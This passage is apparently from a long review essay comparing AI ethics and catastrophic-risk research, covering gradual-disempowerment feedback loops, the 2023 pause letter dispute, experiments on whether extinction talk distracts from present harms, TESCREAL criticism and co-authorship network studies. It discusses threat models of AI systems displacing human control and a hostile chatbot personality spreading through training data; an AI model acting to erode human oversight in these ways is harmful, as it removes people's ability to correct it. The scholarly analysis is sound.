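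Culture has also depended on people. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful beliefs can become. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, a harmful belief might survive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

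Governments need taxpayers to fund them, and police officers and soldiers to keep them in power. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, and machines did the policing, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

These changes could reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising. If laws and public opinion then become friendlier to automation, the companies profit more. Even a sensible remedy may move the problem somewhere else. A government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income, but citizens would then depend for money on a government that no longer relied on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

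Whether losses in the loop shrink or grow with each round depends on how strongly the systems affect each other. The table shows a hypothetical example in which any loss of human influence over one system causes, a year later, a further loss 60% as large in that system and 25% as large in each of the others. Every system included starts with a loss of one point.

| Systems included | Each year's loss as a share of the previous year's | Total loss in each system |
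|---|---|---|
| Economy | 60% | 2.5 points |
| Economy and state | 85% | 6.7 points |
| Economy, state and culture | 110% | Keeps growing |

With these figures, losses would level off in any one or two of the systems, but not in all three together. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think that checks and balances between the systems may fail. But if laws on lobbying and advertising cut the effect of each system on the others from 25% to 15%, each year's loss would be 90% of the previous year's, and the total would level off at 10 points. Nobody knows the real figures, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to start measuring, such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much widely read material they produce.

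The evidence is stronger for some links than for others. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence laws and attitudes, so economic power can become political and cultural power. The share of income going to workers is harder to interpret. It shows how much the economy has relied on people, but it also held steady through a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to more complex ones, whereas AI may eventually compete in nearly all mental work. That is plausible, but if they are right, past automation is weak evidence about whether AI will reduce workers' share.

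Their main evidence about the state comes from "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) relies on the same comparison and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to provide many citizens with jobs and services while giving them little say in politics. Norway had a stable democracy before it found oil and has kept it. So a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may treat them well or badly, and its existing institutions probably make a large difference. But even an oil state needs people to staff its offices and police force, and advanced AI might remove that need too.

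The paper's remedy is to tax AI use by the token, the small unit of text that language models process, before governments lose interest in their citizens. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, the tax could help make governments dependent on AI revenue, which it is meant to guard against, unless lawmakers also protected people's political power.

There is now some evidence about individual users as well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI models for signs that they could leave people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not their own. It distinguishes this from the gradual disempowerment of society, which it describes as more permanent, structural and pervasive. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can still vote, earn a wage and change their mind. A commenter on the LessWrong post that introduced *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted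 more concrete scenarios and more empirical claims like the one about rentier states, which seems fair.

Much of this work came from a small group of researchers. David Krueger co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper by Chan and colleagues, and, with Critch, the 2020 agenda on existential safety. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be. Kasirzadeh's partial agreement with them is more interesting because she came to the subject from work on algorithmic fairness.

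### Would the loss be existential?

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that an accumulative collapse would not end humanity, just as past collapses of civilisations did not. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, so trouble in one region can reach everywhere else, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic supports her claim that a crisis can spread, but it is poor evidence that people can't recover from one. For the collapse to be permanent, something would also have to stop the survivors from rebuilding. In her scenario that might be a large war, in which case much of the danger would come from the weapons.

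Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that isn't existential. This version is much easier to defend. Many longtermists might give such a catastrophe a lower priority, because a society that recovers after a century could still have a very long future, but most other people would want to prevent it as much as an existential one.

Permanence is more central to gradual disempowerment, because people would lose the means to reverse it. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford food and other basic goods. In a milder version, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but the economy increasingly serves purposes that nobody chose. Kulveit and colleagues count even this as an enormous loss of human potential.

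*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that handing decisions to AI need not be bad. It says that people are selfish, close-minded and often incompetent, so an AI system that shared their aims might govern better, and refusing to hand over control could be a serious mistake. It guesses that the risks in Kulveit and colleagues' paper are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. No calculation supports the guess, but it shows that some people who worry about catastrophe consider this version of it a minor one.

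Chan and colleagues offer a reason for caution that applies even if the AI decides well. Drawing on the philosopher Seth Lazar, they say that people who govern themselves need to understand why a decision was made, because otherwise their consent means little. This argument will probably persuade people who watched Dutch parents try to find out what they had done wrong, though it may not persuade those who care only about results.

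### Would anyone stop it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility that, if the process is slow, people may have time to fix problems as they appear, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might become obvious only when it was too late. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, warns that "gradual" is relative and could mean only a few years, which is not long for a legislature.

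Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the most thorough objection from the social sciences. Drawing on science and technology studies and the history of technology, Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes things worse but leaves out feedback that would slow the process down. Their scenarios include hardly any opposition, whereas in reality people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI.

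The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and asks when corrective feedback could no longer contain a crisis, but leaves the answer to later research. It applies more clearly to Kulveit and colleagues' treatment of protest. They suggest that a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect, which assumes that the government gets such tools before its citizens get angry.

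But history doesn't prove Jedlička right. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct effect was often short-lived. Resistance may win workers a larger share of the gains, or it may lead to violence, without doing much to keep institutions dependent on people. Jedlička doesn't promise a good outcome either. The "social singularity" in the title is a sudden break in society that expectations of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives. Just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to, fear of mass unemployment might start a serious conflict while most people still have jobs.

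Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because countries differ. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States and might absorb the shock better. Kulveit and colleagues have an answer to this, which is that countries that hold back may fall behind, so that the most powerful economies end up being those where people have the least control. The strength of that answer depends on how much a country would give up by keeping people involved, which nobody can yet estimate well.

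If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, people might see the problem coming and agree on what to do. In the discussion under Zvi's post, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that even perfectly loyal advisers might fail, and gave the example of local governments in an arms race. Their AI diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might find more sophisticated ways to threaten each other. The co-author was uncertain and said the crux was whether such problems get easier or harder "as everyone gets smarter together". Researchers could at least start to study this question with existing AI agents.

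### Is present injustice only a warning sign?

An account that links present harms to catastrophe could make those harms seem important only because of the link. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and her scenario includes those that could affect society as a whole. The Dutch benefits scandal might not qualify. It ruined families, but in terms of systemic collapse it was almost a success, because the state later began to compensate them and the country carried on.

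None of these authors says that such harms matter only as steps towards something worse. Kasirzadeh wants policymakers to plan for both kinds of risk at once. Critch and Russell count harms to individuals and groups as societal-scale when they are widespread enough, and Chan and colleagues, without referring to extinction, treat the suffering of marginalised people as a reason to act. The objection is therefore more about how a limited budget would be spent than about what they believe. A funder guided by the accumulative hypothesis might pay to protect the power grid and leave others to help the parents.

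Kulveit and colleagues avoid the problem by setting justice aside. They say that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and add in a footnote that they are not arguing about whether those institutions are ethical or just. An AI ethics researcher would ask which people they mean. Sandy had a job, so the economy needed her work, but she still nearly became homeless. Keeping human labour valuable might stop her position from getting worse, but it would not solve her housing problem.

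Some later writers start with the present instead. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, a response on LessWrong, looks at how people already lose influence over their lives and the systems they take part in. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* prompted a discussion about how AI might worsen corruption, coercion and inequality, which already tend to reinforce themselves. One participant preferred to call these "human safety problems", a name that suggests making people safer more than changing institutions.

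From this starting point, both groups could now study how institutions treat people whose work they don't need. Many countries look after pensioners fairly well, perhaps because pensioners vote in large numbers and worked in the past. Asylum seekers who are not allowed to work or vote often do much worse. Comparing such groups would help AI ethics researchers explain present hardship and give catastrophic-risk researchers some evidence about whether political rights can protect people after their labour has lost its value.

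## Why did mutual suspicion persist?

Critch and Russell published their account in 2023, and so did Chan and colleagues. That year, AI ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers quarrelled in public. In March, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter about the dangers of AI drew an angry reply from some of the researchers it cited. Both sides blamed competition, money or power, but this shared style of explanation was evidently not enough to make them allies.

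### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Institute, a non-profit that works mainly on existential risk, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree to one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. The Institute also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated media and liability for harm. Within days more than 2,000 people had signed the letter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

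The Institute's letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper from the fairness conference, in the same note as Bostrom's book on superintelligence, to show that AI can pose profound risks. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, did not welcome this. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on 31 March, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. This was slightly unfair, because the Institute had mentioned propaganda and liability, though not the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies or the artists whose work those companies copy.

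| | The pause letter | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| What is going wrong? | Laboratories are in a race that nobody controls | Companies choose to build ever larger systems for profit |
| What is the danger? | Propaganda, mass unemployment and loss of control over civilisation | Exploited workers, synthetic media and concentrated power, all of which exist already |
| What should governments do? | Enforce a pause if necessary, set up regulators and make developers liable | Make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products do |
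| Who should decide? | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not tech leaders, nor academics who depend on their money, without the people AI affects most |

A legislator could have combined both lists of remedies in one bill, but the disagreement about causes was harder to settle. A race explains why a careful company might feel unable to slow down, but the company can also use it as an excuse. Gebru and colleagues rejected that excuse and called the race "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". Their explanation is also structural, and it counts wealthy backers of the letter among the causes of harm.

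Even a footnote by the Institute caused offence. It listed eugenics and human cloning among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused, presumably to show that people can give up something dangerous. Gebru and colleagues replied that eugenics was a real harm that had never stopped.

Some journalists called the quarrel a schism. Bender objected to the word in a July 2023 post, excerpted by the technology and security website OODA Loop. She thought it was ahistorical to imply that people who fear all-powerful machines and people who study actual harms were once a single group. The history mostly supports her. The two fields had separate origins and, although they had shared conferences, had never been allied. Anyone who wanted an alliance therefore had to persuade each group to trust strangers.

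### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The distraction argument is that focusing on a possible AI catastrophe takes attention and money away from harms already occurring. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote both the 2021 paper and the reply, called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". A June 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

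*Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public should assess risks, disagrees with the editorial. Its title suggests that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should discuss it. That seems right, although a very low bar would also admit made-up disasters, so the evidence still matters.

Häggström points out that the distraction argument depends on how much total attention there is to share. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a year about the dangers of AI, and 60 of them concern present harms. If stories about extinction raise the total to 200 and cut the share on present harms to 40%, newspapers will print 80 articles on present harms, 20 more than before. If the total rises only to 120 and the share still falls to 40%, they will print 48, 12 fewer than before. Determining which case is closer to the truth requires data.

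Political scientists have since tested one version of the argument. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

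Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant at the 5% level after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for running many tests.

| Effect of the existential headlines on ratings of | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
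|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points looks like distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in that study also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. So the experiments give little support to the idea that worrying about extinction makes readers stop worrying about bias.

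People can rate every risk highly, however, while a foundation has to divide a limited budget among causes. Five headlines also differ from years of news coverage. The experiments therefore can't show whether talk of extinction changed which researchers got grants or what lawmakers spent their time on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point. It also describes an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. This could happen even if the public worried about everything equally, because ministers and officials set the agenda.

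Häggström mentions two relevant earlier studies. One found that signs of attention and funding for AI ethics increased substantially over the rest of 2023 after that spring's open letters. But ChatGPT had just made millions of people curious about AI, so AI ethics might have gained even more without the letters. The other study, an experiment with only 82 participants, found that thinking about AI safety first made people more willing to support measures against present harms.

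Budgets would be a better test of whether catastrophic-risk research takes resources from work on present harms. If a foundation that used to pay for audits of welfare software switched to research on superintelligence, the critics would have a strong example. If most of the money for catastrophic-risk research came from donors who would never have paid for such audits, their complaint would be much weaker. Lawmakers' time is more likely to be scarce than donors' money, since a committee can hold only so many hearings. Still, governments already prepare for both floods that come every few years and nuclear accidents that may never come, and few people think planning for one shows contempt for victims of the other.

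*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, welcomed Hoes and Gilardi's result but called Hoes's announcement of it "beyond obnoxious". Hoes had described existential risk as "sci-fi doom". That wording suggests Hoes did not want to flatter catastrophic-risk researchers, which makes the finding a little more credible.

### Money and companies

The Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms in 2018, signed the letter calling for a pause, which would have held the company back. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter presented a view of AI "that benefits the supporters of FLI". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that other critics accused prominent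 signatories of trying to shut out competitors for financial gain.

Early versions of the letter's signature list made matters worse by including Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, neither of whom had signed. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute blamed malicious additions and said it had since tightened its checks.

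Musk's possible motives help explain the suspicion. Scholars such as Whittaker had argued for years that rich companies shape what researchers study, and now a billionaire was funding an organisation that set out to say which dangers mattered. But Musk's motives, whatever they were, are not evidence of Bengio's, or of whether a pause was a good idea.

In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it and went on building more powerful systems. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics scholar, called the statement "openly regulatory interference". An executive may sincerely fear a technology and also see that talking about the fear makes the product sound impressive. Bristow and colleagues note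 that companies can exploit stories about powerful, uncontrollable AI for profit whether or not the stories are true. If so, critics who are right about the companies' motives could still be wrong about the danger.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how catastrophic-risk research grew. Ahmed and colleagues call the field an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In 2022 it received a large amount of money from Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, whose FTX Future Fund supported organisations, research and media projects. The fund dissolved when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community grew stronger and that its members' jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations ensure that it keeps influencing the debate.

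Such a community may struggle to notice its own mistakes. For example, a student might learn about AI risk from a forum, win a prize judged by its members, and then get a grant from one of its readers to forecast when dangerous AI will arrive. The forecast might be excellent, but everyone who had checked it would share some of the same assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped the baggage of academia but may also have lost some of its strengths.

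All this is a reason to want independent checks, but it doesn't show that the community is wrong. Some people outside the community also shared its central worry. *Measuring the Machine* cites a survey from late 2022, before the pause letter, of 327 people from the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body in Bender's own field. In that survey, 58% found artificial general intelligence concerning, and 36% thought a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was a plausible result. These responses don't show that the fear was justified, but they make it harder to attribute it to one movement's funding.

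AI ethics has also taken money from technology companies, which helped pay for the fairness conference. One difference is that many catastrophic-risk researchers work for the companies building the most powerful AI, believing they can do more good there than outside. Critics who think those companies cause the harm will see these researchers as part of the problem, however good their research is.

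### Longtermism

In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru and colleagues also called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed this criticism in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these look forward to a future in which technology greatly improves or replaces human beings.

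Gebru and Torres trace connections between the movements' texts and members, and claim that the movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century British and American eugenicists, who ranked people by supposed intelligence. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the same discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the drive to build artificial general intelligence. In its view, the result is systems that harm marginalised people and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps their makers avoid accountability.

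The critics have a real moral objection. Suppose someone believes that 10 billion people could live in each of the next million centuries. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then, on average, be worth 10 billion lives. Almost nothing anyone could do for the Dutch parents, or for everyone else alive today, would be worth as much. Many longtermists resist this conclusion, but a person whose problems always come second in such a calculation has reason to be wary of those who make it.

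The history is weaker evidence, because an idea can be true even if some of its early proponents were disreputable. Modern statistics also owes a good deal to eugenicists. The TESCREAL label is also easy to apply too broadly. People of Color in Tech (2023) reported that when Bengio began to write about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom, Gebru said Bengio had decided "to FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle. Someone can worry that a machine might escape control without wanting to colonise space. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative at all.

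Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of unfairly quoting Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton had said that machines replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, even though these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström says Gebru and Torres left out the part about bias happening now. A reader who saw only the shortened version would think Hinton cared much less about discrimination than he said he did.

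Häggström sees AI ethics and AI safety as natural allies against "accelerationists", who fear that excessive caution will hold AI back. Torres groups safety researchers with accelerationists, arguing that both ultimately hope for superintelligence and would join forces once they thought the alignment problem solved. Häggström came to understand this argument better than he had expected, and he concedes that there are some signs of what it describes. Catastrophic-risk researchers long avoided even talking about slowing AI down, partly because they didn't want to look like enemies of technology.

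Similar objections came from inside existential-risk studies. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the field relied on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines longtermism with transhumanism and a form of utilitarianism that counts possible future people. Few people hold these views, but the views affect what the field counts as a catastrophe. If humanity stayed on Earth for ever and lived modestly, most people would be relieved, while a techno-utopian might see a terrible waste of potential.

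Cremer and Kemp therefore wanted researchers to study human extinction separately from ideas about the best possible future. They also wanted a more diverse field and more democratic decisions about risk. Cremer later wrote that some colleagues had tried to stop them publishing, and that they had worried about losing funding. She and Kemp both took extinction seriously, so it would be hard to accuse them of misunderstanding the subject or dismissing it as science fiction.

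Häggström reached a similar practical conclusion. He still finds the longtermist argument valid but uses it less in public, because AI could kill people who are alive now. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, without counting anyone in the future. Dropping longtermism would remove one of the critics' main objections, but it would not satisfy those who think the 1% estimate should be zero.

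### Complaints about the critics

Häggström complains that AI ethics scholars who dismiss existential risk rarely explain why. Whittaker called the risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell called it "just science fiction" in a televised debate in June 2023. Häggström replies that a person in 1920 would have said the same about a Moon landing in 1969. This shows only that strange predictions sometimes come true, but that makes strangeness a poor reason to reject one. A better objection would name the step in the argument that fails, for example by arguing that machines can't become that capable or that capable machines would be easy to control.

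Catastrophic-risk researchers also object when critics attribute their views to greed or prejudice. The longer, 2023 version of Bristow and colleagues' paper, *Views on AI aren't binary*, collects several such accusations. One is that elites worry about extinction because AI probably won't hurt them until it has hurt everybody else. There may be some truth in this, since rich people seldom depend on welfare offices. But a parent who fears that AI will kill their children won't like being told that they are really worried about their privileges, and the accusation gives them no reason to change their mind.

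Häggström then does something similar, looking for psychological explanations because he thinks the critics' arguments are weak. He suggests that they may have joked about *The Terminator* so often that they came to believe their own jokes. Or they may see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so find it hard to think about a disaster that kills everyone equally. He admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay. It is also unlikely to persuade the people it describes.

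He had expected each group to tell the other to be quiet, but nearly all such demands came from the AI ethics side. The safety researchers he spoke to had almost no objection to work on bias. That is to their credit, although they were the ones meeting prime ministers in 2023 and so had little reason to complain about how attention was divided.

Another complaint is that the critics' remedies are too vague to apply. Gebru and colleagues wanted regulation that "protects the rights and interests of people", and wanted immigrants, gig workers and artists to have a say. They did not explain how a gig worker would have a say in the design of a language model, or what would happen if artists and immigrants disagreed. But their demand that companies disclose training data was clear enough to write into law. The pause letter was also vague. Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful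 than GPT4", and the signatories wanted future systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that nobody knew how to test.

Bristow and colleagues suggest that institutions give different teams responsibility for different harms, that researchers from many fields work together, and that people have more say over how companies design AI. They also want researchers to test disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi later did, and to act as "surprising validators" by speaking up when they agree with the other side. For example, Bengio could have helped by praising an audit of a hiring program, and Gebru by conceding that one argument about loss of control deserved an answer.

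The advice is sensible, but it works best for misunderstandings. Someone who thinks safety researchers lend respectability to harmful companies won't change their mind because one praises an audit. They would probably want to see the researcher oppose an employer or funder when it mattered. Joining Futerman's proposed coalition against AI companies would have meant doing roughly that.

### The critics in 2026

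The main critics have not softened their views. Bender (2026) argues in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that the term AI covers unrelated technologies and helps companies sell them. She compares modern chatbots to ELIZA, a 1966 program that mostly turned people's statements into questions and still convinced some of them that it understood. In her view, language models, like ELIZA, manipulate only the form of language, and claims that they can reason lack support.

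This part of Bender's argument is less convincing now than when she made it. AI systems now do work that experts find difficult, and whether a system truly understands anything matters little to a person who loses a job to it or whose bank it breaks into. Catastrophic-risk researchers have good reason to say that she underrates what these systems can do.

Bender's account of responsibility is much stronger, and doesn't depend on how capable AI is. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would become a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender replies that a program could make these decisions if they were purely mechanical, but they almost certainly need judgement, so the politicians elected to exercise that judgement are avoiding their duty. Even if Diella were as wise as a good minister, Albanians would still want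 somebody they could vote out.

Bender draws here on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who described how computers make it harder to hold anyone accountable. Many people build, buy and use a system, so each can blame another. Vendors use software licences to deny liability, everybody accepts bugs as normal, and it is easy to blame the computer. Critch and Russell's "diffusion of responsibility" is close to the first of these problems. Yet Bender endorses Gebru and Torres's history, and describes AI as an ideology of oppression and control. She and Critch could probably agree on who should answer for Diella's mistakes without agreeing on much else.

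*Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on Gebru and Torres to argue that the perfect future many safety advocates imagine leaves out Black people and other marginalised groups. It adds that fear of an apocalypse drives these movements to build powerful AI first instead of deterring them from developing it. This is a good point, because a company that believes a rival's AI could end the world has an especially strong reason to hurry. Warnings about catastrophe may therefore intensify the race that the pause letter condemned.

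Some people who want to stop superintelligence now make part of the critics' case. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. In the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Torres had accused longtermists of much the same thing for years. But Hendrycks thinks such people might succeed in building these machines, while Bender thinks they are selling a fantasy.

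## How much do the two research literatures engage with each other?

The quarrels of 2023 involved a few prominent people. Most researchers in both fields kept out of them, so their papers are a better guide to whether the fields work together. Two studies have sorted thousands of these papers. The first looked at who writes with whom, and the second at whether authors discuss the other field at all.

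### Who writes with whom

In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller released an analysis of 6,442 papers on AI ethics or AI safety from twelve conferences since 2020. They measured homophily as the share of co-author pairs in which both researchers work in the same field. It was 83.1%, so about one pair in six crossed between the fields.

If the fields were equally large and people ignored them when choosing co-authors, one might expect a figure of 50%. But that benchmark is too low, because people who write a paper together always have at least that paper in common. Suppose everyone has written three papers, a coin toss decides the field of each paper, and each researcher belongs to the field of most of their papers. Two of them wrote a safety paper together. Each has a 75% chance of belonging to safety, since only one of their other two papers has to be about safety too. The chance that they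 belong to the same field is

0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

although nobody in the example prefers either field. The real figure is well above this, so researchers probably do favour their own side, but less than the bare percentage suggests.

Roytburg and Miller also found that 51% of authors with two or more papers were mixed, meaning they had published in both fields. If each paper were equally likely to be in either field, half of the authors with two papers would be mixed, and three quarters of those with three. So authors specialise to some extent, but they hardly form two closed camps. The 51% is compatible with the 83.1%, because someone with nine safety papers and one on fairness counts as mixed even if nearly all their co-authors work on safety.

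Roytburg and Miller also report that about 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the fields, and conclude that contact depends on a handful of people. Among authors, they found that the best-connected 5% accounted for 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains leading from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the field labels at random among the same researchers, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people seem to connect this network however its members are divided, so the concentration is weak evidence about ethics and safety in particular.

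They call the connection extremely fragile because removing the 100 best-connected people reduced the share of chains that ran through the top 1% of authors from 58% to zero. The share also fell to zero in the shuffled network.

The distances between researchers are more informative. The table shows the share of pairs who are linked through co-authors within a given number of steps. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two.

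| Pair | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics researchers | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

If the field labels were assigned at random, 21.5% of pairs with one ethics and one safety researcher would be within five steps of each other, so there is a real gap between the fields. But at five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to reach a given safety researcher than another ethics researcher. The pattern looks more like a fairly tightly connected safety field and a scattered ethics field than two opposing camps.

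### What the labels measure

All these results depend on which papers count as "safety" and which as "ethics". Roytburg and Miller first searched for keywords. The safety list included "loss of control" and "power-seeking", but also "interpretability", "testing" and "validation". On 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the search found most of the relevant ones but also many irrelevant ones, with false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore used a language model to classify each remaining paper as mainly about safety, mainly about ethics or about neither. Two people checked 120 of these classifications and agreed with nearly all of them.

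The model could not label a paper as both safety and ethics. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher wrote a paper that combined their fields, it would get only one label, and the study would miss the most direct kind of cooperation. Bristow and colleagues argue that a simple binary describes the debate about AI poorly, but the study can't test this claim because its method allows only two labels.

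The definition of safety also matters a great deal. *Whose Safety?* used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers under a narrower definition, based on what leading AI companies treat as dangerous: misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. It put general work on making models reliable or explaining their outputs in a separate class. The two collections share 4,317 papers, and the table shows how the narrower scheme sorted them.

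| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The classification schemes mostly agree on which papers are about ethics, but nearly three quarters of the papers that one scheme labels as safety lose that label under another. Many of these papers cover problems such as keeping an image classifier accurate when the pictures are blurred. The researchers who wrote them may never have thought about human extinction, so a lack of contact between them and AI ethics researchers is weak evidence of how much contact AI ethics researchers have with the catastrophic-risk researchers who wrote about structural risk.

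Uncertain labels also make the 51% figure less reliable. If each of an author's ten safety papers had a one-in-ten chance of being mislabelled as ethics, the author would have a 65% chance of being counted as mixed.

The narrower definition is also an imperfect measure of concern about catastrophe. Of the 2,182 papers that *Whose Safety?* counts as safety, only 28 are mainly about deception by AI, biological weapons, tests for dangerous capabilities, or controlling AI systems that might resist. More than a third of the 2,182 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Some interpretability researchers fear a catastrophe and others just find the puzzle interesting, and it is rarely possible to tell which from an abstract.

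The two fields already share most of their conferences. In *Whose Safety?*, 97% of safety papers and 66% of ethics papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language processing. The three ethics conferences in the sample published only 63 safety papers in six years. Roytburg and Miller recommend shared conferences, but someone who wanted to bring the fields together could start at the big conferences where both already present their work. Roytburg and Miller's other suggestions seem more useful there, such as a benchmark that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats different groups fairly.

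### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh directly studied what researchers think of people they have never worked with, which co-authorship can't show. They expanded their analysis in an October 2026 version. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model read them in full, except for 19 whose full text was not online. The model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4.

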